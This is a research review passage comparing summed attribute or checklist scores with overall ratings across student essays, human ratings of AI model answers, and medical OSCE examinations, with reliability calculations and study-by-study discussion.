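Schipolowski and Böhme (2016), in *Assessment of writing ability in secondary education*, compared summed scores on yes-or-no criteria with overall ratings of short texts by 1,365 German eighth-graders. Seven raters applied the 14 criteria, such as correct punctuation or the presence of the main arguments. Another group of seven gave a global rating, then separate ratings for content, style and correct language. Two people belonged to both groups.

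The sum of all 14 criteria had a reliability of 0.73, compared with 0.46 for a typical single criterion, as supporters of adding up scores would expect. The sum was also slightly more reliable than the global rating, at 0.69. These reliabilities limit the correlation between the sum and the global rating to about 0.71.

Schipolowski and Böhme correlated matching parts of the two scoring systems, such as content with content, on four tasks. After they corrected for unreliability, the correlations were between 0.81 and 1, except for one of 0.63. The researchers concluded that both systems measured essentially the same abilities. This is good evidence for the weakest claim about sums of separate ratings, that they predict overall ratings across a wide range of answers.

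This study is weaker evidence that experts can judge many traits separately. The global rating correlated between 0.94 and 0.98 with content after correction, even though raters finished one scale for all the texts before starting the next. The correlations for correct language were lower, at 0.65 to 0.76. However, the students wrote only 76 to 100 words per task on average, which leaves little room for content and style to differ.

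Han and Huang (2017), in *Examining the Impact of Scoring Methods on the Institutional EFL Writing Assessment*, had ten raters at a Turkish university score the same 36 essays twice, first holistically and three weeks later with a weighted list of five criteria. The raters didn't know they would see the essays again. Han and Huang ran a generalizability study, which divides the variation in scores among its sources, such as the essays, the raters and the scoring method.

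Differences between essays explained 40.8% of the variation in scores. Some essays did consistently better under one method than the other, but this explained only 0.84%, so if very many raters had scored the essays both ways, the two sets of averages would have correlated at about 0.98. The dependability of a single rater's scores was only 0.43 for holistic scoring and 0.41 for the weighted list. If one rater scored each essay holistically and a different rater used the weighted list, the correlation between their scores could therefore be at most about 0.42, even though the two methods rank essays almost identically when many raters' scores are averaged.

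Another 12.5% of the variation came from individual raters' opinions of particular essays, which persisted across the two methods. A rater who especially liked an essay in the first round tended to like it in the second. The study therefore can't show whether the criteria captured what the raters valued or the raters chose criterion scores to fit an opinion they already had.

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, used public essay collections in which different people gave the holistic and trait scores. To avoid choosing weights for the traits, they counted one essay as better than another only if it scored at least as high on every trait and higher on at least one. They measured how well this ordering agreed with the holistic scores using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair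 alike and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.59, 0.66 and 0.68 on three essay questions. Without ties, a tau of 0.6 would mean that the two rankings agreed on the order of four pairs in five. Part of the disagreement arose because the trait rubrics included conventions, which the holistic raters had to ignore.

When GPT-4o, an AI model from 2024, gave both kinds of score, they agreed more closely than people's did (tau between 0.76 and 0.84), even though the model scored each trait in a separate request and couldn't see its other scores. The comparison is rough because the model's scores included fractions, which produced fewer ties. Still, the result suggests that scoring traits separately doesn't make the scores independent if the same rater reads the essay the same way each time.

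### Telling the explanations apart

Summed trait scores may correlate highly with a holistic score because the traits capture quality, or because the rater's overall impression produced the trait scores, as with the markers Sadler describes. Using separate raters for each trait and for the holistic score, as Lai and colleagues did, prevents one person's impression from linking the scores. All the raters may still reward length, so researchers must also measure length and similar features or keep them equal. For a stronger test, researchers could change one trait and leave the rest alone, for example by adding spelling mistakes to a copy of an essay to see whether its reasoning score falls. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) reports a similar test in which AI models rate one attribute of an item with and without good or bad news about an unrelated attribute.

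The German result supports adding up trait scores. But if those scores barely differ, the total is mostly an overall rating that took longer to produce. The total may still be more reliable than a single overall rating, though the separate scores explain the grade less well than they seem to. A low mark for voice, for example, may reflect the rater's opinion of the whole essay.

Before holists cite a modest correlation between trait totals and overall grades as evidence against the totals, they need to compare it with the highest correlation the scores' reliability allows. Even a correlation that high doesn't refute holists if the markers chose the overall grade first, because they may have adjusted the trait scores to match it.

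### From student essays to expert work

Halo also occurs when people judge professional work. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed significantly about staff, but their ratings showed both leniency and halo. Experts who score written answers are probably susceptible to halo too.

The size of the correlations is much less likely to carry over to expert-level answers. Schoolchildren and language learners differ widely in basic skill, which raises or lowers several traits at once. Expert-level answers may instead differ because each writer had to choose between strengths. Answer A used its space for a damages estimate and a summary, while B used it to examine the accepted late deliveries. Among such answers, completeness and judgement could be unrelated or even negatively correlated.

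Similar answers are also harder to score reliably. Suppose scores have a reliability of 0.8 for answers of mixed quality, so real differences account for 80 parts of the variance and error for 20. If real differences among expert-level answers are half as large, they contribute only 20 parts, because variance grows with the square of the differences. Reliability then falls to 0.5, and two such scores can't be expected to correlate above 0.5. A low correlation between a rubric total and an expert's overall rating is therefore especially hard to interpret when all the answers are good.

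Length may matter less when writers have no 30-minute limit, but researchers still need to control for it, since the better answers in JudgmentBench were nearly always longer. The essay studies also had no trait for professional judgement. The closest was development of ideas, but a seventh-grader's ability to support a point with details has little in common with a lawyer's ability to tell when a contract can safely be ended. Lai and colleagues' design would suit expert answers well. Some lawyers could score only the soundness of the recommendation and others only its completeness, using pairs in which one answer is sounder and the other more complete.

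## How well attribute ratings predict overall ratings of AI answers

AI developers have collected attribute scores and overall verdicts on far more answers than essay researchers have. They wanted both because a model that learns only from people's overall preferences can pick up accidental patterns, such as a preference for long answers, that can't be detected from a single score.

### The HelpSteer datasets

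*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) published 37,120 answers with five ratings each. An Nvidia language model wrote four answers to each of about 10,000 prompts. Around 200 trained contractors who had passed a test rated the answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four attributes, without comparing them with one another. Correctness meant including all the relevant facts without errors, and coherence meant consistent and clear expression. Complexity meant intellectual depth, from answers anyone could write to those that require expertise. Verbosity meant the amount of detail.

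| Attribute | Mean score | Standard deviation | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.84 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Coherence | 3.30 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Verbosity | 1.53 | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| Complexity | 1.44 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

A weighted sum of the four attributes, with weights fitted by regression, accounts for 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. That looks like strong support for adding up scores, but correctness alone accounts for $0.8525^2$, or 72.7%. Among answers with the same correctness score, the other three attributes therefore explain only about 1% of the remaining variation:

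$$\frac{0.730-0.727}{1-0.727}\approx 0.01.$$

Correctness may predict helpfulness so well because its definition includes completeness, which makes it close to a rating of the whole answer. If the same contractor gave all five scores for an answer, a halo effect would also raise the correlation.

Complexity, the attribute closest to expert depth, had the weakest relation to helpfulness. However, its low mean shows that most answers were basic. They averaged about 500 characters, and many prompts asked for things such as a summary or a rewritten passage, where depth is of little use. So the ratings can't show how much depth matters in work such as a legal memo.

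The choice of attributes made a large difference. Wang and colleagues also examined Open Assistant, an earlier dataset in which volunteers rated quality, creativity and humour. Quality had a correlation of only 0.34 with creativity and −0.10 with humour.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected overall preferences instead of attribute scores, so its data can't be used to correlate attributes with overall quality. For each of 40,476 comparisons, three to five people said which of two answers was better and by how much, on a scale from −3 to 3, and explained why in 10 to 50 words. The annotators were better qualified, though. Those who judged science and engineering answers needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed software engineering experience.

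Agreement among these annotators was very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, but the researchers had first removed much of the disagreement. They kept the three ratings of each comparison that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if even those differed by more than two points. The dropped comparisons may include pairs like A and B in the contract case, where good judges weigh the answers' strengths differently.

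### Predicting choices from a list of features

Developers often train a *preference model*, which learns from people's choices to give any answer a single score. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, built this score from separate features. They wrote 13 questions about an answer, such as whether it is factually correct, gives enough detail or repeats itself. A language model responded to each question separately with a number from 1 to 10. Length was the fourteenth feature. The researchers put all the features on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and calculated how far the two answers in each pair differed on each one. They then used logistic regression to find the weights $\lambda_c$ that best predicted people's choices:

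$$P(\text{B beats A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_c \lambda_c\,(x_{B,c}-x_{A,c})}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with each answer's latent score replaced by a weighted sum of its features $x_c$. When GPT-3.5 rated the features of an AI assistant's replies, the largest weights were 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235 for enough detail and 0.187 for factuality. An answer one standard deviation better than another on all three, and equal on everything else, would win about 66% of the time.

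The weights depended heavily on which model rated the features. When Flan-T5, a smaller model, rated them, helpfulness dropped from first to ninth and attention to the user's context rose from tenth to first. Weight can shift between correlated features with little effect on the predictions, as Dawes's flat maximum suggests, so these weights are poor evidence of what people value. The list also isn't a pure test of separate attributes, because "helpfulness" is close to an overall rating.

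Go and colleagues compared their method with preference models that score each answer as a whole. Each method picked the answer it scored highest out of 16 from a small language model, and Claude 2 compared that pick with one drawn at random from the same 16. The table shows how often Claude 2 preferred the pick. HH-RLHF contains choices between an AI assistant's replies, and SHP contains preferences between replies that people wrote on online forums.

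| Method | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| 14 features rated by GPT-3.5 | 81% | 67% |
| 14 features rated by Flan-T5 | 74% | 58% |
| Undivided model built from Flan-T5 | 59% | 56% |
| Undivided model trained on more data | 83% | 62% |

With the same Flan-T5 model and training data, the list of 14 attributes did much better than a single overall score on HH-RLHF, though the difference on SHP was well within the margin of error. But most of this advantage didn't come from dividing quality into attributes. When Flan-T5 rated only helpfulness, its picks won 71% of the time on HH-RLHF, compared with 74% when it rated all 14 attributes, a difference of about one standard error. A single-score model trained on more data also did about as well as the best list.

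Claude was an imperfect judge for this test because it was instructed to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, all close to features on the list. The answers were also far below expert level. One reply to a question about what people can make with the programming language Java was the single word "Robots". GPT-3.5 gave an above-average factuality score to a reply that dated the Mona Lisa to the late eighteenth century.

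Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, compared how accurately Go and colleagues' list of features and lists produced by an automatic method predicted human choices in new pairs. The automatic method has GPT-4o compare each answer in a sample with five others and propose features that set it apart. After removing near-duplicates, it keeps the features that most help another language model predict the text of the answers. It doesn't use people's choices to select features. The researchers then had GPT-4 rate new answers on each feature and fitted the weights as before.

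| Features | Accuracy on HH-RLHF | Accuracy on SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Go and colleagues' 14 | 68.9% | 65.9% |
| 5 automatic | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| 14 automatic | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| 50 automatic | 68.1% | 67.9% |

Random guessing would predict 50% of the choices correctly. Longer lists of features predicted more accurately, but going from 14 to 50 features added less than three percentage points, and even the best lists predicted about a third of the choices wrongly. Some of those errors arise because people disagree about which answer is better, rather than because the lists miss part of an answer's quality. Suppose two people agree on 70% of pairs, and each independently picks the better answer with the same probability $q$ on every pair. Then $q^2+(1-q)^2=0.7$, so $q$ is about 0.82, and even a perfect measure of quality would predict one person's choice only 82% of the time. Bravansky and colleagues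 compared lists only with each other, so their results don't show how much accuracy is lost by using a list instead of a model that doesn't divide quality into features.

### Errors that overall ratings miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had different people give the attribute and overall ratings. They collected 900 texts, mostly by AI models, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. Crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error:

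- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- claims or offers that a chatbot shouldn't make
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misstatement of information in the request
- self-contradiction

Other crowdworkers rated the texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The researchers then predicted the overall ratings from the errors with a Lasso regression, which chooses the weights $w_k$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

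$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i-b-\sum_k w_k e_{ik}\Big)^2+\alpha\sum_k|w_k|.$$

Here $y_i$ is the overall rating of text $i$, and $e_{ik}$ is 1 if the text contains error $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The last term penalises large weights, so the weights of weak predictors become exactly zero. Six of the ten errors kept nonzero weights. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and misstatements of the request had much smaller ones.

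An error can get zero weight because it is rare, even if people don't tolerate it. If the errors are uncorrelated, the regression penalty reduces the weight of an error that occurs in a share $p$ of the texts by $\alpha/[p(1-p)]$. Hosking and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01, so an error found in 1% of texts would have to lower the rating by about a full point to get any weight. The errors with zero weight, such as harmful content, all occurred in less than 1% of texts. But rarity doesn't explain the low weight on factual errors, which crowdworkers marked in about 6% of texts, compared with about 2% for refusals.

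More likely, the raters missed most factual errors. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told AI models to write in different tones and personally checked 300 of the texts.

| Tone requested | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

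The researchers' percentages are rough because the 300 texts were spread over five conditions. Still, the researchers found twice as many errors in the authoritative texts as in the cautious ones, while crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative texts. Assertiveness also correlated 0.68 with overall ratings. In the earlier crossover example, a reader was better off if a wrong answer was hesitant, but these raters often couldn't apply that preference because they didn't know which answers were wrong. A rubric with weights fitted to their overall ratings would therefore undervalue factual accuracy, and one whose scores differed from theirs might be better.

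Hosking and colleagues also ran a check similar to the test suggested for essays, in which researchers change one trait and see whether the scores for others change. To check crowdworkers' attention, they showed some texts with the wrong request, which made the texts irrelevant but didn't change the facts in them. The instructions told crowdworkers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, but they still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched texts, though not more repetition, refusals or formatting errors. A general impression may therefore affect ratings of attributes that are hard to check more than ratings of those that are easy to see. Some crowdworkers may also have ignored the instructions and counted true statements on the wrong topic as errors.

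Checking a text for errors also influenced crowdworkers' overall ratings, which correlated more strongly with the errors than other people's overall ratings did. When the same person rates both the attributes and the overall quality, the list of attributes can change their idea of overall quality, which makes the list look more complete than it is.

### Length and formatting

People's attribute ratings can also reflect features the attributes don't mention. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers by 21 AI models from 1 to 100. In each conversation, participants also rated their preferred answer on seven attributes, including factuality, creativity and helpfulness.

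Among answers to the same question, an answer one standard deviation longer received about 5.6 more points, controlling for other features of the text and for which model wrote it. Lists and headings raised the rating by 1.9 points, and refusals or disclaimers lowered it by 2.1 points.

People also rated longer answers as slightly more factual and informative, and answers with lists as slightly more helpful and creative (standardised coefficients of 0.06 to 0.09). The density of numbers and names, a rough measure of specific information, had almost no relation to perceived factuality. Because the associations with length and lists were weak, and longer answers may actually contain more information, these results don't show that people based all seven attribute ratings on length alone.

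When Chen and colleagues averaged each model's scores on each of the seven attributes, the averages correlated 0.92 with one another. This suggests a single underlying quality, but the correlation could also be high because averaging removes much of the noise and the 21 models may have differed widely in general ability. The attributes also carried some separate information. People who had said beforehand that an attribute mattered to them gave relatively higher ratings to models that *other* people had found strong on it. This pattern disappeared when the researchers matched people's priorities with the wrong attributes.

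Chen and colleagues also tested whether a more flexible rule for combining features predicted ratings better. A weighted sum of text features, adjusted for the model and the answer's position on the screen, ordered 65.8% of new pairs correctly. Boosted decision trees, which can use thresholds and interactions, did only about 0.8 percentage points better than a comparable linear model. Qian and colleagues also found that changing the rule makes little difference. But Chen and colleagues' features were measurements such as word count and similarity to the question. None showed whether an answer was correct, so the crossover between correctness and confidence couldn't have appeared in this test.

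### Why a good fit can fail among strong answers

These datasets mix answers of very different quality. In PRISM, the best and worst answers to the same question typically differed by 52 points out of 100. A list of attributes that predicts ratings well across such a mix may do much worse when all the answers are strong, as the earlier example of range restriction showed.

Suppose that the sum of the attribute scores correlates $r$ with quality across all answers. A researcher then selects a group of strong answers in which the standard deviation of quality is $u$ times the original. The expected correlation within this group is

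$$r_u=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}.$$

If the sum of the attribute ratings has a correlation of $r = 0.80$ with quality, quality accounts for 64% of the variance in the sum, and the other 36% is unrelated. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 30% of its original value, the first part shrinks to $0.3^2 \times 0.64 = 0.0576$ and the second stays at 0.36. The correlation then falls to $0.24/\sqrt{0.36+0.0576}$, or about 0.37. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the chance that the sum ranks two randomly chosen answers correctly falls from about 80% to 62%.

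| Correlation across all answers | Half the spread | 30% of the spread | 10% of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 0.854, as in HelpSteer's regression | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

The formula assumes that the sum rises with quality in a straight line, that its scatter around the line is the same at every level of quality, and that the researcher selects answers by quality itself. If strong answers all score near the maximum, the line flattens at the top and the correlation will be lower than the formula predicts. The correlation will be higher than predicted if graders make most of their mistakes on weak answers. A researcher who selects answers indirectly, for example by taking only those from the best models, may reduce the spread of quality less than she expects.

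One person's overall rating also becomes less reliable when the answers are similar in quality, so researchers have to compare attribute ratings and overall ratings on the same strong answers to find out which method is better.

The formula can also overestimate how well attributes predict the overall ratings of strong answers, because strong answers may differ from one another in other ways than answers of mixed quality do. In HelpSteer, correctness accounted for nearly all of the attributes' ability to predict helpfulness. If every answer is correct, correctness can't separate them, and the other three attributes explained only about 1% of the differences in helpfulness that correctness left unexplained. The other 99% is a mixture of rating noise and qualities missing from the list, and the published correlations aren't enough to determine how much is due to each.

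### Raters without specialist knowledge

Few of these ratings came from experts. HelpSteer's contractors had passed an English test and learned the rating guidelines, but they didn't need to know the subject of the answers. Hosking and colleagues recruited crowdworkers who were native English speakers, and PRISM's participants were crowdworkers chosen for geographic and demographic variety. Wang and colleagues recruited specialists for part of HelpSteer3-Preference but didn't ask them for attribute scores. The questions came from ordinary chatbot conversations. About 12% of the comparisons were in science and engineering and 22% in programming, with no separate groups for law or medicine.

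The results therefore support using attribute scores to predict overall ratings across a wide range of answers, but they barely test whether the scores can rank expert-level answers correctly. With expert raters, the fit could be better or worse. Experts would notice more factual errors, so their overall ratings might follow correctness more closely. But they would also notice good judgement that a list of four or fourteen attributes leaves out, which could weaken the fit. A crowdworker who reads the two contract answers may not realise why the accepted late deliveries matter. She would then give B no credit for raising them, so a list that omits the point could still predict her overall rating accurately.

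## Clinical examinations and how checklists score experts

The essay studies mostly compared writers who differed in basic skill. Medical schools have compared people with very different amounts of professional experience, and their examiners often score the same performance with both a checklist and an overall rating.

Ronald Harden and colleagues proposed the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) in the early 1970s. Candidates do one task at each of a series of timed stations, such as examining a joint or interviewing a standardised patient, a person trained to present the same case to every candidate. An examiner watches and scores the performance. A checklist names specific actions, such as asking when the symptoms began, and the examiner usually marks each one as done or not done. The examiner may also give a global rating of the whole performance, or use one instead of the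 checklist.

### Experienced physicians with the lowest checklist scores

The best-known evidence against checklists comes from a small study of psychiatric interviews. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 clinical clerks (medical students on hospital placements), 14 family practice residents (doctors still in training) and 14 practising family physicians. Each did two 15-minute interviews with standardised patients. An examiner completed a yes-or-no checklist of what each interview covered and rated the interview on five five-point scales, which together made up the global score.

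The family physicians had the highest global scores and the lowest checklist scores. Both differences were statistically significant. In an eight-station psychiatry examination a year earlier, residents received higher global ratings than clerks but similar checklist scores.

Everyone in the 1999 study also gave a diagnosis two minutes into each interview and again at the end. All three groups were more accurate at the end, with no significant differences between them. Despite their low checklist scores, the physicians' diagnoses weren't clearly worse, which suggests that many of the items they missed weren't essential. But their diagnoses weren't clearly better either, so they don't confirm the high global ratings. With 14 people per group and only two cases, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

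The global score in this study was a total of separately rated attributes. In 2003 Hodges and McIlroy also found that global ratings of separate dimensions were substantially more internally consistent than checklists. These comparisons are therefore often between many small items and a few broad attributes rated by an expert, so a better result for global ratings does not always support holistic judgment.

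### How a shortcut loses points

The usual explanation for the 1999 result is that experienced doctors recognise a condition after a few well-chosen questions, while students work through everything they were taught to ask. Suppose a checklist has 20 items worth a point each, and five of them decide the diagnosis. A student asks three of the decisive questions and 13 routine ones, and scores 16. An experienced doctor asks all five decisive questions and five routine ones, and scores 10. The doctor would score higher only if each decisive item counted more than four times as much as a routine one.

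A physician can earn a checklist point for asking another question after the first answers have settled the diagnosis, even though that question may add nothing. A physician who skips it hasn't necessarily left out anything useful.

Recordings of such interviews give this explanation only modest support. In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) coded every utterance in videotaped interviews, again with 14 people from each of the three groups. Questions made up 76% of the clerks' utterances and 67% of the physicians'. If both groups spoke equally often, the physicians asked about 12% fewer questions, which is not a large reduction. The groups differed significantly only in their pattern of summary statements. About a third of the physicians' utterances were statements such as empathic comments, explanations and summaries, so they may have lost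 points partly because a list of questions doesn't credit these.

A checklist also doesn't record why a candidate asked a question. Chumley (2008), in *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?*, imagines two students who see a patient with a headache. One asks about vision changes and nausea because something the patient said suggests migraine. The other asks because those questions are part of a routine the student uses with every patient. Both get the points, although a physician watching could see that the first understands headaches better.

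Chumley also thinks the way panels write checklists favours routine items. Experts differ widely in what they would ask a particular patient, so a panel keeps the items on which everyone agrees, and many of those need no specialised knowledge. She recommends that schools abandon or rethink checklists, but considers them ideal for skills with the same steps every time, such as starting an intravenous line. She cites only the 1999 study for her claim that experts generally score low on checklists.

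### Residents at 27 stations

Two psychiatry stations are a small basis for a general rule. Wood and Pugh (2019), in *Are rating scales really better than checklists*, tested such a rule with internal medicine residents in their first four years of training at the University of Ottawa, who took a nine-station examination every year. They used three years of results, with 73, 85 and 86 residents and 27 different stations. They put checklist scores and average ratings on a common scale, then tested at each station whether scores rose with training and whether one measure rose more than the other.

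The ratings and checklist scores rose equally at 13 stations, and the ratings alone rose at only one. Ten of the 12 structured oral stations, where residents had to gather data, reach a diagnosis and plan treatment, showed differences between years of training. Few of the physical examination stations and none of the three communication stations did.

The single exception may be chance, because 27 tests at the usual 5% level would produce between one and two false positives on average even if the two measures were equally sensitive everywhere. But each examination had only about 20 residents from each year of training, too few to detect small differences reliably at a single station.

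Wood and Pugh consider it a major limitation that the same examiner completed the checklist and gave the ratings, because each score could have influenced the other. This may explain some of the agreement, but it can't easily explain why the 1999 study had a different result, since one examiner also gave both scores there and they still moved in opposite directions.

The two studies also used different checklists and tested different people. The Ottawa checklists concentrated on the key features of each case rather than listing everything a candidate could do. The Ottawa stations were hard enough for fourth-year residents, while Hodges and colleagues designed theirs for clerks. Wood and Pugh tested no practising specialists. Checklist scores may rise throughout training and fall only later, when doctors have seen enough patients to skip steps. Both results could then be right, but only the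 earlier study bears directly on experts.

### When one examiner gives both scores

A high correlation between the two scores can hide disagreements that matter. In *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015) examined stations at a UK medical school where the same examiner gave a checklist score and a global grade. The school uses the global grades to set the pass mark. It fits a straight line that predicts checklist scores from global grades, and the pass mark is the score the line predicts for a borderline student. At one station, where the correlation was about 0.77, the results for 230 students were:

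| Checklist result | Global grade: clear fail | Borderline | Clear pass or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | 26 | 166 |
| Fail | 7 | 22 | 9 |

Pell and colleagues count 35 students (15.2%) as mismatches. Of these, 26 passed the checklist with only a borderline grade from the examiner, and nine failed it although the examiner considered them a clear pass. The 26 count as mismatches only if one treats "borderline" as a kind of failure. The examiner gave no clear fail to anyone who passed the checklist, so the two results directly contradicted each other for only nine students, about 4%.

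To test whether the mismatches lean one way, they used McNemar's statistic, which compares the two kinds of mismatch, $b$ and $c$:

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(26-9)^2}{35}\approx 8.3.$$

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, so at this station the checklist was the more lenient measure. Pell and colleagues suggest that examiners often notice problems, such as unsafe practice or unprofessional behaviour, that the checklist doesn't cover properly. At another station most mismatches went the other way, with 25 students failing the checklist despite a clear pass from the examiner and eight in the opposite position. Over four years, about 15% to 20% of the school's stations had substantial disagreement between the two scores or very lopsided results among borderline students.

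Adding up scores from many stations makes such disagreements harder to see. Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores*, report on 36 final-year students in Rwanda who each went through 15 stations. Examiners filled in a 20-mark checklist and then gave a global rating of fail, borderline or pass. The two scores correlated 0.92 across the whole examination, but the correlation was often much lower at single stations where it could be calculated, and as low as 0.28 at one. No student failed a station on the checklist, while examiners gave six global fails in 540 judgements. Ibrahim and colleagues take this as evidence that global ratings discriminate better, but six judgements are few, and nobody checked independently whether those students deserved to fail. At two stations, examiners passed everybody, so the global rating didn't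 discriminate between students there.

### Separate examiners

The halo effect makes it hard to interpret two scores from one examiner, so studies with separate examiners are more informative. In *Comparing the psychometric properties of checklists and global rating scales*, Regehr, MacRae and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgery residents, who operated on bench models at eight stations. At each station, one surgeon completed a checklist and then a global rating, and a second surgeon gave only a global rating.

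Reliability across stations was 0.79 for the checklist, 0.89 for the global rating made after the checklist, and 0.85 for the global rating made without it. The checklist alone accounted for 58.4% of the variation in residents' years of training, and adding the same surgeon's global rating raised this to 71.1%. Completing the checklist first didn't improve the global rating. The researchers found a very similar pattern when they used the scores to predict independent evaluations of the finished operations.

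The checklist did worse partly because it was noisier. Its correlation with training was $\sqrt{0.584}$, or 0.76, and the global rating's can't have been above $\sqrt{0.711}$, or 0.84. Dividing each by the square root of its reliability removes the effect of noise:

$$\frac{0.76}{\sqrt{0.79}}\approx 0.86,\qquad \frac{0.84}{\sqrt{0.89}}\approx 0.89.$$

More than half of the gap disappears. A school could make checklist scores more reliable by adding stations, but it would need about 17 to match the reliability that the global rating reached with eight. The global rating's advantage here is more in efficiency than in what the score measures.

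In a 1996 experiment that Pell and colleagues cite, examiners scored 39 medical students with detailed checklists and 57 others with a single global rating at each of the same eight stations. This meant that no examiner had filled in a checklist before giving a global rating. The two methods were equally reliable, both between examiners and across stations, and correlated about equally with a multiple-choice test. However, the students were just finishing their pre-clinical studies, and few would have known enough to take an expert's shortcuts.

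A much larger study suggests that global ratings can measure something other than what they are meant to. *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies* used data on 1,587 candidates for a medical licence. In two psychiatric cases, one physician completed a checklist and another a rating scale, and both also rated how the candidate dealt with the patient. The items on the rating scales, which were written for each case, were more consistent with one another (0.87 and 0.79) than the checklist items were (0.55 and 0.64). But after correction for noise, the rating scale scores correlated most strongly with the ratings of patient interaction. Under several clinical headings, the physicians may have been rating bedside manner, which matters in a doctor but is different from diagnostic skill.

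### What 45 simulation studies found

Wood and Pugh also cite a 2015 systematic review that brought together 45 studies in which examiners used both kinds of form in simulations. Pooled across the studies that reported each figure, the reliabilities were:

| Kind of reliability | Checklists | Global ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Across items on the form | 0.66 | 0.92 |
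| Across stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Checklists did about as well as global ratings in agreement between raters and in distinguishing trainees at different levels, although critics had expected them to do worse on both. Of the studies that Wood and Pugh count, seven favoured rating scales, two favoured checklists and 25 found no difference. Global ratings were very consistent across items, but this is weak evidence in their favour because a halo effect would also produce it. Their greater consistency across stations is better evidence, because each station normally has its own examiner, so one examiner's general impression can't carry over to the next.

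The two formats correlated 0.76 on average. Given the reliabilities in the table's first row, the highest correlation one could expect is $\sqrt{0.81\times0.78}$, or about 0.79, so apart from measurement error the two formats ranked people almost identically. This comparison is rough because the pooled figures come from different sets of studies, and in some studies the same rater may have completed both forms.

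Most of the 45 studies concerned surgery, endoscopy, resuscitation or anaesthesia. Skipping a step is dangerous in much of this work, so experts can take fewer shortcuts than in a diagnostic interview. Two further simulation studies are consistent with this. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, both forms separated 45 physicians by level of expertise, although the checklist used five-point scales instead of yes-or-no items. In *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments*, scores on both forms rose slightly with training in simulated paediatric emergencies.

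### Checklists of decisive actions

If experts lose points for skipping routine steps, an examiner can remove those steps from the checklist. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, compared checklists with and without such steps. Faculty at four medical schools wrote checklists of about 20 items for six cases, and four clinicians then selected the items that help distinguish between competing diagnoses. Earlier research on physical examinations had found that scores on such items generalised better than scores on comprehensive lists. In the invented case above, a list of the five decisive questions would give the physician 5 out of 5 and the student 3 out of 5.

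Shortening the list doesn't solve the opposite problem, in which a candidate does nearly everything right but makes one disastrous mistake. Researchers studying clinical procedures found that trainees could score highly on a checklist and still be incompetent, because one serious error lowered their score only slightly. It would be better to cap the total score after a serious error or to fail the candidate automatically.

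Examiners can also keep more of the checklist and weight its items. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020) describes a final-year examination with about 13 items per station. Some items cover a single key action and others combine several related ones, such as everything involved in prescribing. An important item might give 0, 1 or 4 points for work that is inadequate, adequate or excellent. When Homer and colleagues rescored a recent examination with simple marks of 0 or 1, the overall result changed for eight candidates, or 3%. Five passed only under the simple scheme, and three passed only under the weighted one.

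Weights changed few results, as Dawes's flat maximum would predict, but the changes were among candidates near the pass mark. Homer and colleagues assume that about a tenth of candidates are in that group, so the 3% of all candidates whose results changed make up roughly 30% of it. They don't show that the weighted scheme made the right decision about the eight affected candidates. The weighted scores matched examiners' global grades slightly better, but that could be expected of a scheme built on examiners' priorities. The simple scheme also removed partial credit from some items, so the weights weren't the only difference between the schemes.

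Critics of OSCE checklists were mostly objecting to long yes-or-no lists, and many schools have since replaced those with lists that look more like a set of expert judgements. Pell and colleagues note that the main US licensing examination dropped its history-taking checklist because it discriminated poorly. Where a clinician now uses a checklist item to judge whether the prescribing was adequate or excellent, the checklist differs little from a rating scale.

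### Experience as a stand-in for quality

Most of these studies judge a scoring method by whether its scores rise with training or experience. This check is reasonable because a method that consistently ranked students above good doctors would be flawed. But more experienced doctors aren't better at everything. Wood and Pugh cite earlier work in which internal medicine residents' communication skills didn't improve during training, so scores at a communication station may be correct even if they don't rise with training.

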